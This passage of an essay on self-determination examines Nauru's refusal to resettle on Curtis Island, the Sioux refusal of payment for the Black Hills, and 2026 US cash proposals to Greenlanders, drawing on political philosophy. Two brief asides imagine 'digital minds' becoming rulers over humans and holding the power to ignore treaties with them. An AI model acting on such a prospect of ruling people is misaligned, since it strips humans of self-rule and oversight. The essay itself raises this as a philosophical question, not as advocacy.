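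The offer looks less generous beside what mining had cost the Nauruans. The Phosphate Commissioners estimated that covering the mined land with new soil would cost £128 million, more than ten times the cost of moving the people. Helen Hughes, an economist who advised the Nauruans in 1964, found that their phosphate sold for a third to a half of the open-market price. She estimated that a fair return would have brought them £2 million to £5 million a year in recent years. The whole Curtis Island plan would therefore have cost two to five years of that income.

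In September 1963 Reginald Marsh, the Australian official in charge of resettlement, came to Nauru with colour films of Curtis Island. He mentioned that television would soon reach the nearby town of Rockhampton. The Council later told the United Nations mission that "attractive landscapes had nothing to do with forms of government". It added that Nauruans could watch television just as well under a government above the municipal level.

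### Which powers were in dispute

In June 1962 the Council had asked for a sovereign Nauruan nation, linked to Australia by a treaty of friendship. Its model was Western Samoa, which had become independent that January and then made such a treaty with New Zealand. By 1964 the Council was willing to leave several powers to Australia. The minister responsible, Charles Barnes, listed most of them in a public statement, although the Council disputed his wording on defence and quarantine. *Nauru* (Viviani, 1970), a history of the island's politics, adds civil aviation.

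| Matter | What the Nauruans proposed | What Australia offered |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Nauruan ownership | Nauruan ownership |
| Local services and by-laws | Nauruan control | Nauruan control, through a local council |
| Citizenship | Nauruan only | Australian |
| Taxation, customs and immigration | Nauruan law | Australian law |
| Defence, quarantine and civil aviation | Australian control | Australian control |
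| Foreign affairs | Australia to act for them by agreement | Australian control |
| Sovereignty | Nauruan | Australian, within the state of Queensland |

The two sides nearly agreed on defence and local services. They disagreed about the Nauruans' legal status, who could tax them, who could settle among them, and who would have final authority.

Australian officials and Nauruan leaders also described the local powers differently. In May 1963, NZPA-Reuter's *Problems Over New Home For Nauruans* reported the Australian administrator of Nauru as saying that the settlers would run their own local administration and make domestic laws for their community. The Nauruans saw this as a town council under the government of Queensland, and complained that it would have less power in some respects than they already had. Queensland could have changed or abolished such a council by ordinary law.

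Freehold would not have given the Nauruans everything on the island either, because a private firm already had the right to mine its mineral sands. Australia thought it inconvenient to revoke this right and suggested that the Nauruans go into partnership with the firm, which would restore any land it mined. According to Viviani, the Nauruan delegation replied that this was "a situation with which we are familiar already".

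As Australian citizens, the Nauruans would have had a vote on the matters that Australia kept for itself. But they would have been about one in 4,000 of the population, too few to have much influence on national laws about customs or immigration.

Australia had a serious reason for refusing more. Only a spit of sand separates Curtis Island from the mainland at low tide, and few governments would accept a foreign state there. But the United Nations mission doubted that the two sides had explored every option between a town council and full sovereignty. Hughes pointed out that nobody had even looked into dual nationality.

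### Why the Nauruans refused

The talks broke down in Canberra in July and August 1964. The Nauruan delegation, led by Head Chief Hammer DeRoburt, asked Australia to stop buying land on Curtis Island and said the Nauruans would stay on Nauru. The Council admitted that life there would not be as good, or as Western, as life on an island near Australia, but it was prepared to accept this to preserve the Nauruans' identity as a nation.

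Attachment to home explains little of the refusal. Nauruan leaders had told the United Nations in 1961, 1962 and 1963 that they would not go back on the decision to move. By Barnes's account, they still agreed that Curtis Island was generally suitable when they withdrew in 1964. They were willing to leave Nauru for that island, but only if they could govern themselves there. This is the best evidence in the case that they cared about political control, though it does not show why.

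Fear of racism was one reason for the refusal. In The Press' *Nauruans Angry* (1964), DeRoburt says a guide told Nauruans visiting Curtis Island to hide who they were, and that one resident had talked of punching the first of them to come ashore. Australia still restricted non-white immigration, and Queensland did not let all Aboriginal people vote in state elections until 1965. The Nauruans would have lived near white Queenslanders even under their own plan. Fear of racism therefore helps to explain why they wanted their own government, rather than being a competing explanation for their refusal.

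The Nauruans also distrusted the mining powers, with some cause. In December 1960 the Council had called the first resettlement plan generous but unsatisfactory, and Australian representatives quoted the first half of that sentence for years. In April 1962 the Council asked by telegram whether municipal government was the most it could hope for. The minister's reply left the matter open, and Marsh confirmed the answer only about eighteen months later. The Phosphate Commissioners would not reveal their costs or let the Nauruans bring an economic adviser to the royalty talks of 1963. People who have been treated like this may want power mainly for protection.

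Some of the disputed powers were also worth money. Nauruans paid no tax at home and would have paid Australian taxes on Curtis Island. One way they planned to earn a living there was to run a free port, which required control of customs. Hughes noted that Australia had not assessed whether the island could support them, so doubts about jobs may also have made the offer less attractive.

The wish to control phosphate income is harder to separate from the wish for independence. At the same conference in 1964, the delegation asked Australia to transfer ownership of the deposits, and the Council wrote soon afterwards that independence would be impossible without them. But the Nauruans had first demanded a sovereign state two years earlier, for an island that had no phosphate. Phosphate better explains why they thought they could afford to stay on Nauru than why they refused to go to Curtis Island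 as Australians.

A handful of leaders made these decisions without a referendum. However, Marsh had presented the Australian plan at public meetings in 1963, and at the end of that year voters re-elected every sitting member of the Council.

### Independence and bankruptcy

After giving up on resettlement, the Nauruans pressed for the phosphate and a government of their own. Viviani describes how they hired economists and lawyers and met each Australian rejection with a larger demand. The royalty rose from 3s 8d a ton in 1964 (about 37 cents in Australia's later decimal currency) to $4.50 by 1967. That June the three governments agreed to sell the Nauruans the whole industry for about $20 million and to buy its phosphate at $11 a ton.

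Australia still hoped to keep control of defence and foreign affairs, but the Nauruans refused, and Australia conceded in October. Nauru became independent on 31 January 1968. Victor Eoaeo, an experienced Nauruan politician, had objected in a petition to the United Nations that the change was too hurried and that Nauruans were not ready to run the administration.

Independence made Nauruans very rich for a time. Hughes writes in *From Riches to Rags* that Nauru once had the second-highest output per head in the world, after Saudi Arabia. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says that Nauru's phosphate trust fund was once valued at over A$1.7 billion. That is about A$140,000 for each of the roughly 12,000 people who lived there in 2004, more than the Curtis Island offer was worth per person, even in 2016 dollars.

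By 2004 most of this wealth had gone. Time's *Can Nauru Stay Afloat?* reported that receivers were trying to recover about A$240 million that Nauru owed an American lender. Gregory, in the New Zealand Herald, reported that public servants had gone unpaid for more than five months and that food was running short. Hughes mostly blamed bad economic policy and unsuitable political institutions, which had led to waste and corruption, though she also mentioned foreign "predators" in the Pacific. Nauru later came to depend heavily on money from a centre where Australia held asylum seekers, which the Lowy Institute put at about half of Nauru's domestic revenue.

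Refusing Curtis Island caused only part of this loss. A committee of experts had concluded in 1966 that the Nauruans could live on their investments after the phosphate ran out, so staying on Nauru did not have to end in bankruptcy. Australia was also responsible for land that its miners had ruined before independence, and it settled Nauru's suit over the damage at the International Court of Justice in 1993 for A$107 million. But on Curtis Island the Nauruans would have been Australian citizens, and they would have kept their pensions, hospitals and right to work on the mainland even if every investment had failed. Most of the loss fell on the children and grandchildren of the generation that chose independence and enjoyed its best years.

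### What the United Nations required

The General Assembly had passed two resolutions relevant to the choice in December 1960. Resolution 1514 declares that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. It passed by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including Australia and Britain.

Australia's conduct on Nauru fits badly with this rule. When the Nauruans asked for a legislature, Australia told the United Nations that institutions of self-government should reflect a people's political maturity. In 1964 it told the Council that the question was closely tied to resettlement. The Nauruans replied that 95 percent of them could read and write, and that a small population should be easier to govern than a large one.

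The resolution says who should bear the risk when an unprepared country becomes independent, without claiming that the country will do well. A colonial power allowed to wait until its subjects are ready can always find some way in which they are not, and it can keep them unready by giving them no experience of government. An earlier United Nations mission had noticed this on Nauru, where leaders dealt only with minor communal matters and so had no practice in making hard decisions.

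But the same resolution condemns attempts to break up a country's territory. It therefore supported the Nauruans' claim to govern Nauru while giving Australia a reason not to hand over part of Queensland.

Under Resolution 1541, a people can reach full self-government through independence, free association with another state or integration into another state. Free association requires that the people choose it, write their own constitution and remain free to change their status later. Integration requires equal citizenship. The people should already have free political institutions and should choose integration knowingly, by a democratic vote.

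Australia was in effect offering integration to a people who had no legislature. The Nauruans wanted independence, with some functions left to Australia by treaty. Free association, which the Cook Islands chose with New Zealand in 1965, lay between the two. Eoaeo would have preferred something similar for Nauru. On Curtis Island, free association would have let the Nauruans one day take the island out of Australia, which was what Australia feared.

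### Whether a good ruler can wrong a people

Suppose Australia had paid the full price for phosphate, Queensland had been free of racism, and Australian officials would have governed Curtis Island more competently than the Nauruans themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether the Nauruans would still have had a complaint, and what it would have been.

In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz argue that when a group's culture shapes most of its members' lives, their well-being depends partly on whether the group flourishes and whether others respect it. Members usually understand the group's needs better than outsiders do, and care more about them. If they are a large majority in a territory, they should therefore decide whether it governs itself, as long as they respect the rights of everyone else.

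This argument supports the Nauruans' claim to Nauru better than their claim to Curtis Island, where they did not yet live. Even on Nauru they were only 54 percent of residents, and most of the others were migrant workers with no political representation. The argument is also weak against the imaginary Australia, because if outsiders really did understand the Nauruans' needs and serve them, the main reason for self-government would disappear.

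Iris Marion Young's *Two Concepts of Self-Determination* (2001) does give the Nauruans a complaint. Young argues that a people is self-determining when nobody dominates it, in Pettit's sense, rather than when everybody leaves it alone. Neighbours affect each other, so they should settle some matters in shared institutions where each has a real say. Australia could insist on quarantine rules, since a cattle disease might cross the sand at low tide, but the Nauruans could insist on helping to write them. A council that Queensland could abolish would leave the Nauruans dominated. Young's theory supports something close to the middle course that the United Nations mission had in mind, with guarantees that neither side could remove alone.

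Lea Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) that colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. She thinks this would be wrong even without cruelty or theft, and whether or not the colonized people had a prior right to their land. Nauru under an Australian administrator is a clear example. The offer of equal citizenship on Curtis Island is less clear, because its terms might have been fair. But Ypi thinks the way an association comes about matters too, and this offer came from governments that controlled the Nauruans' income and were mining their island. She would have no objection if the two peoples had negotiated as equals and agreed to unite. Her argument against colonial rule therefore doesn't show that every people needs its own state.

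In *The Value of Self-Determination* (2016), Anna Stilz discusses a case very like the imaginary one. Suppose the United States had annexed its part of occupied Germany after 1945, protected everyone's rights and let the inhabitants vote in American elections. Stilz thinks this would still have wronged them, because people have an interest in living under institutions they can see as their own work, and a vote among a much larger people does not secure this. Of the four accounts, hers comes closest to the Nauruan delegates' statement that Nauruans would cease to exist as a separate people if they became Australian citizens.

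Stilz's argument faces a difficulty because nobody creates a country's institutions alone. Eoaeo lost the argument about independence and had to live under a constitution that he thought premature. It is not obvious why being outvoted by Nauruans should be better for him than being outvoted by Australians. Stilz can answer that Eoaeo still wanted to make decisions with other Nauruans, even when they disagreed. That seems true, since he sat in the convention that wrote the constitution and went on proposing amendments. It would not be true of someone who would rather have been Australian, and that person may have a complaint against independence.

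### Judging self-rule by its results

Instrumentalists think self-rule matters only for its results. John Stuart Mill held an early and ugly version of this view in *On Liberty* (1859), where he defended despotism over "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. Richard Arneson makes no such distinction between peoples in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004). He argues that a vote is a small amount of power over other people's lives and that nobody has a basic right to such power, so we should give it to whoever will use it best in the long run.

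Independence gave a few politicians control over the savings of everyone on Nauru, including children not yet born at the time of the vote, and the country later went bankrupt. It may be little comfort to a child whose school cannot pay its teachers that Nauruans lost the money rather than Australians.

But the results also count against the outsiders. Under Australian administration the Nauruans received a small fraction of what their phosphate was worth, and the royalty rose twelvefold in the three years after they began to bargain seriously. A comparison with nearby Ocean Island shows that political standing brought the Nauruans a great deal of money, which they later wasted. Ocean Island also had phosphate, but in 1886 Britain and Germany had drawn a line between the two islands, and Ocean Island became a British colony with no United Nations body to supervise it. In the foreword to Viviani's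 book, the historian H. E. Maude says that the Ocean Islanders had once received higher royalties than the Nauruans. By 1967 they were getting 70 cents a ton while the Nauruans got $4.50, and over $3.50 a ton of Ocean Island's phosphate money went to the colony's administration.

An instrumentalist could accept all this and still support independence in 1968, perhaps with the trust fund under independent managers. They would reach a different conclusion from Stilz only if a ruler were reliably wiser and kinder than the people it ruled. No colonial power has come close to that, but digital minds might. The instrumental case for human self-rule would then rest on doubts about whether they would stay kind, while Stilz's argument would be as strong as before.

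In 2003, according to The Conversation, Australia's foreign minister again suggested moving the whole population, because Nauru was bankrupt and seemed to have no future. Nauru's president refused, saying that moving to Australia would undermine the country's identity and culture. This is weaker evidence of what Nauruans wanted than a referendum would have been, since a president has an interest in keeping a country to lead. But by then Nauru's leaders knew that independence could end in bankruptcy.

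## The Sioux refuse payment for the Black Hills

The Nauruans could turn down Australia's offer before anything had changed, but the Sioux received theirs a century after their land was taken. The Sioux, who also call themselves the Oceti Sakowin, are a group of peoples of the northern Great Plains that includes the Lakota and Dakota. The United States took the Black Hills of South Dakota from them in 1877. In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them compensation. The tribes have never accepted the money, although some of their reservations are among the poorest places in the country.

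### A treaty that required three-fourths consent

In 1868, after a war that went well for the Sioux, the United States signed the Treaty of Fort Laramie with them. It reserved about half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". To entrench the reservation's borders, Article XII made any later treaty giving up any of this land invalid unless three-fourths of the adult men signed it.

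In 1874 an Army expedition under George Custer confirmed gold in the Black Hills, and prospectors moved in. The next year the government offered $6 million to buy the land or $400,000 a year to rent it. Sioux leaders knew about the gold and would not sell for less than $70 million, so the talks failed. That November, President Grant secretly decided that the Army should stop keeping miners out.

War followed. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but the Army took the weapons and horses of those who later surrendered, leaving them dependent on government food. In August Congress voted to stop feeding the Sioux unless they gave up the hills. A federal commission then brought a treaty it had already written and showed it only to chiefs and other leading men. About 10 percent of the adult men signed. Congress enacted the terms anyway on 28 February 1877, taking more than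 seven million acres in return for rations.

Article XII failed because the Sioux had no way to enforce it. They could not sue the United States over the treaty until Congress passed a special law in 1920 allowing it. A treaty between humans and digital minds could contain the same clause, but the weaker side would be equally unable to enforce it if the stronger side controlled the army, the courts and the food supply.

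### From $17.1 million to $106 million

The Sioux sued in 1923 and lost in 1942. They tried again before the Indian Claims Commission, which Congress had created in 1946 to hear old tribal grievances, and won in 1974. The next year a federal court held that the 1942 ruling barred their constitutional claim, even though its judges thought a "more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" would probably never be found in American history. Congress removed that obstacle in 1978.

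The constitutional claim mattered because the Sioux would receive interest only if it succeeded. Congress could act as a trustee for the tribes, managing their property for their benefit, or it could take their land for public purposes and owe them compensation under the Constitution. The courts told these apart by asking whether Congress had made a good-faith effort to pay the land's full value. If so, Congress had changed the tribe's property from land into money, as a trustee may do.

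The Supreme Court agreed with the lower court that Congress had made no such effort in 1877. The government pointed out that it had since spent at least $43 million on food for the Sioux, but the Court replied that the rations were in return for depriving them of their hunting way of life, not payment for the hills.

This test protects a tribe from underpayment but not from a sale it never agreed to. If Congress had paid the full value in 1877, the Sioux would probably have had no constitutional claim, even if all of them had refused to sign.

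The Court put the value of the land in 1877 at $17.1 million, which is less than $2.50 an acre, and upheld interest of 5 percent a year. From February 1877 to the judgment in June 1980 is about 103⅓ years. With simple interest, the total in millions of dollars is

17.1 × (1 + 0.05 × 103⅓) ≈ 105.4.

The exact award was $105,994,430.52. Most of the difference is the $450,000 that the U.S. Court of Claims awarded, without interest, in *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979) for gold that miners had removed before the taking. The rest is mainly another month's interest on the land.

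Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, an introduction to the case for students, describes the interest as compound. Compound interest would have produced about $2.6 billion, 25 times as much.

The award itself then earned interest. The best dated figure comes from Ross Swimmer, who oversaw the account from 2003 to 2009 as the government's special trustee for American Indians. He told Fritz and Sreenivasan, in a 2011 report for the American broadcaster PBS, that the account was worth $1 billion. This implies growth of about 7.5 percent a year since 1980, which is plausible because government bonds paid very high interest in the early 1980s.

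Later figures are estimates. Teaching American History gives "more than $2 billion" without a date or source. Some totals include a separate award of $40.2 million for other land that the Sioux gave up in the 1868 treaty. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Independent Auditors' Reports on the Tribal and Other Trust Funds* (2024) lists a total of $7.2 billion in about 4,300 accounts, held mainly for tribes, but gives no separate figure for the Sioux.

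### Why the tribes leave the money alone

The Sioux refuse the payment mainly because they think accepting it would turn the taking of the Black Hills into a sale. PBS (2011) reported that the tribes regarded the payment as invalid because the land had never been for sale. Theresa Two Bulls, a former president of the Oglala Sioux Tribe, added that accepting it would end the United States' remaining treaty obligations to them.

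They also object to the amount and to how the government would distribute it. Swimmer calculated that $1 billion divided among 100,000 people would be $10,000 each. That was little more than a year's average income in Shannon County, on the Oglala's Pine Ridge reservation, where half the children lived in poverty. The Nauruans had refused an offer several times as large relative to local incomes. Mario Gonzalez, a lawyer for the Oglala, expected people to spend such payments within a year or two, leaving the tribes with neither the money nor the land.

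The tribes refused money in place of land, but they have not rejected money altogether. In 2011 Gonzalez hoped for shared ownership of more than a million acres of federal land in the hills, along with financial compensation. He said the tribes did not want private property or Mount Rushmore, which is in the Black Hills.

The question came up again in 2025, when a CNN reporter asked the Interior Department for the fund's current balance. *Black Hills still not for sale, Oglala Sioux Tribe rejects FOIA request* (Nauman, 2025) reports the tribe's argument that if the balance became public, companies would bargain harder with the tribe and individuals would press for immediate payments. The tribe's president, Frank Star Comes Out, called the request an "underhanded" way to get the Oglala to accept the 1980 award implicitly, but offered to hold nation-to-nation talks with the Interior Secretary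 about resolving the claims "without having to sell out our homelands".

By June 2026, all nine tribes in South Dakota had voted to develop a bill for Congress that would return federal land in the Black Hills, as Perez (2026) reported in *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal*. Native News Online put the area at roughly 1.2 million acres. The early draft leaves out private land and does not settle any claims under the 1868 treaty, according to *All Nine South Dakota Tribes Pass Resolutions Supporting Developing Legislation*, a press release from the Indigenous campaign group NDN Collective. The tribes could therefore accept the land without giving up their position that the taking was illegal.

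Senator Bill Bradley introduced a similar bill in 1985, but it never passed either house, and two of the eight tribes then involved withdrew their support. President Obama later offered to meet the tribes about the hills if they first agreed on a proposal among themselves. The votes of 2026 are a step towards such agreement, though agreeing on a bill's terms is harder than agreeing to draft one.

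Refusing the money probably no longer protects the claim in court. Under the law that created the claims commission, payment ends a claim. In *United States v. Dann* (1985), a case about the Western Shoshone of Nevada, the Supreme Court held that the government had "paid" a tribe once it put the money in a Treasury account for the tribe, even if the tribe never took any. The refusal may matter more in politics, since the Sioux can still tell Congress that they never agreed to a sale.

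Congress could also end the refusal by ordering the government to distribute the money the Sioux have left in the Treasury. *Timbisha Shoshone Tribe v. Salazar*, another case about the Western Shoshone, explains that when several tribes share an award, the Interior Secretary needs their consent to divide it, and without that consent the matter goes to Congress. The Western Shoshone had also refused their money and asked for some of their land back, but Congress ordered the fund distributed in 2004.

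### Members who wanted their share

Some Sioux have wanted the money. *Lawsuit over Black Hills trust fund dismissed* (Red Lodge, 2011) reports that 19 members of eight tribes sued the Interior Department in 2009 to make it distribute both awards. Their lawyer said the government would never give the hills back. The Rosebud Sioux Tribe joined the case to oppose the plaintiffs.

The U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota dismissed the suit in *Different Horse v. Salazar* (2011). The judge held that the awards belonged to the tribes as political bodies, so no member could claim a share. The case also could not go ahead without the tribes, which were immune from lawsuits. All eight tribes had passed resolutions against distributing the money. The judge said it was understandable that the members wanted a share before they died, but that their disagreement with their own governments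 was an internal matter for the tribes.

Here the tribes' right of self-government worked against some of their own members. Their position was much like Eoaeo's on Nauru. Their complaint may have been stronger than his, because many were very poor and they were asking only for a share of money that already existed. But any payment to them might have weakened the land claim of those who wanted to wait.

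It is unclear how many people agreed with them. Fritz and Sreenivasan mentioned polls in which younger Sioux were more willing to accept the money. In *There's more to the Black Hills Settlement than meets the eye*, Davies, a columnist and member of the Oglala tribe, writes that all the tribes wanted the money in 1980 and had hired their lawyer to get it. Davies adds that many people who now call the land sacred were then eager for a payment of $500. According to Davies, Gonzalez persuaded one tribe, the Oglala, to seek a court order stopping payment, and there was no time to ask the others.

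That is a good reason not to treat the refusal as unanimous or ancient. But the claims commission could award only money, as Davies acknowledges, so hiring a lawyer to pursue a claim there did not show that the tribes preferred money to land.

### A nation inside another state

The Sioux tribes have their own councils, courts and police, but they govern within the United States. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Cherokees asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia from imposing its laws on them. Chief Justice John Marshall called tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relationship with the United States to that of a ward with a guardian. The Court would not hear the case because the Cherokees were not a foreign state. A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The two decisions gave tribes some protection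 from the states but left them under federal power.

In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override treaties with Indians and that courts must presume Congress had acted in good faith. The case concerned an 1867 treaty with the Kiowas, Comanches and Apaches, which had the same three-fourths rule as the Sioux treaty. In 1900 Congress opened much of their reservation to settlers under an agreement that too few men had signed.

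In the Black Hills case, the Court refused to apply that presumption to claims for compensation, but it did not deny that Congress could break the treaty. As the judge in the 2011 case pointed out, the Court had considered only what the United States owed for taking the land, not whether it could take it.

In Pettit's terms, this leaves the tribes dominated. Congress has done much to strengthen tribal governments since the 1970s, but a later Congress could weaken them again. The Sioux can vote in American elections, but if they number about 100,000, the round figure Swimmer used, they are roughly one in 3,000 Americans. They have considerable internal self-determination but little say in national decisions, and they cannot veto changes to their own status. A few self-governing territories elsewhere can, including the Åland Islands in Finland.

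### Owning land and having the final say over it

A landowner can usually decide who may enter a field and what to grow there. Jurisdiction is the authority to make laws for the field, tax it, and try people for crimes committed there. The history of the reservations shows how far ownership can be separated from jurisdiction.

In 1887 Congress passed the General Allotment Act, which let the government divide reservations into private plots for individual Indians and sell the rest to settlers. Supporters hoped that owning farms would turn Indians into ordinary American citizens. Indian landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. A separate 1889 law broke the Great Sioux Reservation into several smaller ones and opened about nine million acres to settlers. This time the government did collect signatures from three-fourths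 of the Sioux men, though it put them under heavy pressure to sign.

Many reservations now contain land owned by outsiders, which can limit what a tribe may govern. In *Plains Commerce Bank v. Long Family Land and Cattle Co.* (2008), a bank had sold land it owned on the Cheyenne River Sioux reservation to non-Indians on better terms than it had offered a family of Indian ranchers. A tribal jury found that the bank had discriminated against the family, but the Supreme Court held that the tribal court had no authority over the sale. Although the land was inside the reservation, neither it nor the bank belonged to the tribe.

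*McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) went the other way. Jimcy McGirt, a citizen of the Seminole Nation, argued that Oklahoma had no power to try him because his crimes had taken place on the Creek reservation. Most people assumed the reservation had disappeared a century earlier, and non-Indians owned most of the land, including much of Tulsa. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the reservation still existed because Congress had never clearly abolished it, so only the federal government could try McGirt. The decision changed which government could prosecute many of Tulsa's residents without changing who owned the houses there.

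Two years later, *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* gave some of this power back to the state. Victor Castro-Huerta, who was not Indian, had neglected his Cherokee stepdaughter in Tulsa. Many lawyers had thought only the federal government could try a non-Indian for a crime against an Indian on a reservation. The Court, again by five to four, held that states could do so too, without the tribes' consent, because reservations are part of the state around them.

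Both cases remain law because they concern different defendants, but they start from opposite assumptions. In *McGirt* the state lost authority unless Congress had clearly ended the reservation, while in *Castro-Huerta* it kept authority unless federal law had clearly removed it. Congress could reverse either decision by passing a law.

If the Sioux tribes accepted their money and spent it on land in the Black Hills, they would not automatically gain the right to govern that land. In *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005), a tribe in New York had bought back parts of its old reservation and claimed that it no longer owed the city property tax on them. The Supreme Court held that the tribe could not revive its ancient sovereignty by buying land on the open market. A tribe can ask the federal government to hold such land in trust, which usually exempts it from state taxation and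 puts it under tribal authority, but the government can refuse.

Fortune (2024) describes a purchase on a much smaller scale. The Cheyenne River Youth Project, a Native-led nonprofit, bought nearly 40 acres beside Bear Butte, a mountain sacred to the Lakota. As the owner, it can welcome people who come to pray, but it cannot decide what happens in the state park next door.

Bull (2026), in *U.S. Forest Service and 11 tribes sign historic agreement*, reports that the Forest Service agreed in March 2026 to consult eleven tribes about more than 13,000 acres around Black Elk Peak. The agreement gives the tribes a formal role on land they do not own. It waives no treaty rights, but it is not binding. Boyd Gourneau, chairman of the Lower Brule Sioux Tribe, said he would have preferred a document with "more bite".

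| Land | Owner | Who governs it |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 acres near Bear Butte | A Native-led nonprofit | Mainly South Dakota and the county |
| The Black Elk Wilderness | The United States | Mainly the Forest Service, which consults the tribes |
| Land held in trust on a reservation | The United States, on a tribe's behalf | Mainly the tribe, subject to Congress |
| A non-Indian's house on the Creek reservation | The householder | Oklahoma, the Creek Nation and the United States, depending on the matter |

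### Sacred land and an unlawful taking

The refusal is weaker evidence about self-government than it may seem. The Black Hills are the spiritual centre of the Lakota world, and experiments have found that people often refuse money for things they hold sacred. A family might refuse to sell its ancestors' graves without caring who governs the cemetery. The Nauruans are a clearer case in this respect, because they were willing to leave their homeland if they could govern themselves elsewhere.

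The way the United States took the hills is another reason to refuse the money. Someone whose watch has been stolen may not want the thief's money, even if they would have sold the watch for the same price a week earlier. The Sioux objection to the award is partly like this, since nobody can consent to a sale after losing the power to prevent it. This supports the distinction between selling a right and being compensated for losing it, but it doesn't show how much the Sioux would have wanted for the hills in a free sale.

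The talks of 1875 came closest to a free negotiation, though they were hardly free, because miners were already entering the hills. The Sioux leaders did name a price there. If they meant it seriously, they did not then regard the hills as beyond price, but they may have chosen a sum that the government was sure to reject. The government later took the land for a promise of food, and courts eventually valued it at about a quarter of what the leaders had asked.

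The refusal also continues by default. The Interior Department cannot divide the money until the tribes agree, and their members cannot force them to, so the fund would stay where it is even if many people privately wanted a share. Waiting harms the tribes less than it harms their members, because the fund keeps growing while members grow old and die.

The Sioux would have kept their councils and courts if they had accepted the award, and refusing it has not given them any new powers. The best evidence that political control matters to them is that they insist on dealing with the United States nation to nation, and on keeping the treaty that recognized them as a people whose consent was necessary.

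The bill the tribes are drafting could provide better evidence. Prospectors hold some 8,800 active mining claims in South Dakota, which NDN Collective says cover about 17 percent of the Black Hills. The tribes want to stop mining there to protect the water. Congress might offer them ownership of the federal land but keep control of mining. If they rejected that offer, attachment to the land alone would not easily explain their refusal.

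## Cash offers to Greenlanders in 2026

The United States offered the Sioux money through their tribes, for land it had already taken. In January 2026, American officials discussed paying Greenlanders directly to change their island's political status. Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark with about 57,000 inhabitants, most of them Inuit. President Trump said the United States needed the island for its security, partly against Russia and China.

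Two of the four unnamed sources in Reuters' *US administration mulls payments to sway Greenlanders to join US* (2026) said that US officials had discussed lump sums of $10,000 to $100,000 per person. The money was meant to help persuade Greenlanders to leave Denmark and perhaps join the United States. These were internal discussions, not a formal offer. Profit (2026), a Pakistani business magazine, reported that it was unclear when or how the government would pay, or what Greenlanders would have to do in return.

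The lowest figure would have cost

57,000 × $10,000 = $570 million,

and the highest ten times as much, or $5.7 billion. Congress would have had to approve the spending, and the idea was unpopular. YouGov (2026) found that Americans were five times as likely to oppose such payments as to support them.

TRT World's *US weighs cash offer to lure Greenland away from Denmark* (2026) describes one way the plan might have worked. The payments could have encouraged Greenlanders to vote for independence. Greenland could then have signed a Compact of Free Association, a version of the status that the Cook Islands have with New Zealand, and the United States would have provided defence and some public services in return for military access.

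### Greenland's position within Denmark

Greenland was a Danish colony until 1953 and has gradually taken over most of its domestic affairs, including its minerals. Its Self-Government Act of 2009, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Greenland, Denmark, and U.S. Relations* (2026), recognizes Greenlanders as "a people pursuant to international law with the right of self-determination". Denmark remains responsible for defence, monetary policy, citizenship, the supreme court and most foreign affairs.

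Article 21 of the Act lets the people of Greenland decide whether to become independent. If they decide to, their government negotiates an agreement with Denmark. The agreement then needs the consent of both parliaments and approval in a Greenlandic referendum. Greenlanders have a legal route to independence that the Sioux lack, although the Danish parliament could refuse its consent.

Denmark also pays Greenland a grant of around $630 million a year, or about $11,000 for each inhabitant. The payments American officials discussed ranged from less than one year of this grant to about nine years of it. If people invested $100,000 each at a real return of 4 percent, they would receive $4,000 a year. At that return, replacing the grant permanently would take about $275,000 per person, unless Washington paid a subsidy of its own.

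Bruegel's *Why US designs on Greenland will ultimately end in compromise* (2026) estimated that a generous offer would have to be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars per person, if not millions. It pointed out that Greenlanders have free health care, free university tuition with a monthly stipend, and about a year of paid parental leave. A Greenlander could therefore turn down $100,000 simply because it was a bad deal.

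An offer's political value would have depended on the status that came with it. The discussions covered several possible statuses, and one member of Congress introduced a bill to annex Greenland and later make it a state.

| Status | Greenland's vote in the larger state | How Greenland could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government within Denmark | 2 of the 179 seats in the Danish parliament | Referendum and an agreement with Denmark |
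| Free association with the United States | None | By ending the compact, though some American defence rights might continue |
| American territory | Usually one delegate in the House of Representatives, who cannot vote on final passage of laws | Only if Congress agreed |
| American state | Two senators and at least one representative | No right to leave on its own |

Statehood would have given Greenlanders an outsized political voice, since they would have elected about 2 percent of the Senate while making up less than 0.02 percent of the American population. But they would have given up the right to choose their status, and Congress and the president would have controlled much of what their own parliament now decides.

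### Replies and a security agreement

Four days before the payment story appeared, Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, wrote "No more fantasies about annexation" in response to Trump. After it appeared, the leaders of five Greenlandic parties wrote in a joint statement, according to Fortune (2026), "We must decide the future of our country ourselves." They also rejected pressure from other countries to hurry or delay that decision. One of the leaders was Pele Broberg, whose party, Naleraq, is the most prominent supporter of independence.

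In *Greenland minister rejects US overtures to buy the territory* (Beardsley, 2026), Naaja Nathanielsen, the minister for mining and business, said of the United States, "We want collaboration. We don't want to be Americans." She also said that Greenland wanted to stop relying on the Danish grant, but that mining revenue would take time to build up.

Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, replied by defending a different right, her country's sovereignty. She said on 22 January that Denmark could negotiate about security, investment and the economy, but not about its sovereignty. Danish sovereignty protected Greenlanders from an American takeover, but Greenland's independence would end it. Nielsen had said on 13 January that if Greenlanders had to choose between the United States and Denmark "here and now", they would choose Denmark.

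Trump had repeatedly declined to rule out force. On 17 January he threatened Denmark and seven other European countries with tariffs until they reached a deal for the "Complete and Total purchase of Greenland". Four days later he said he did not intend to use force, and soon afterwards dropped the tariff threat.

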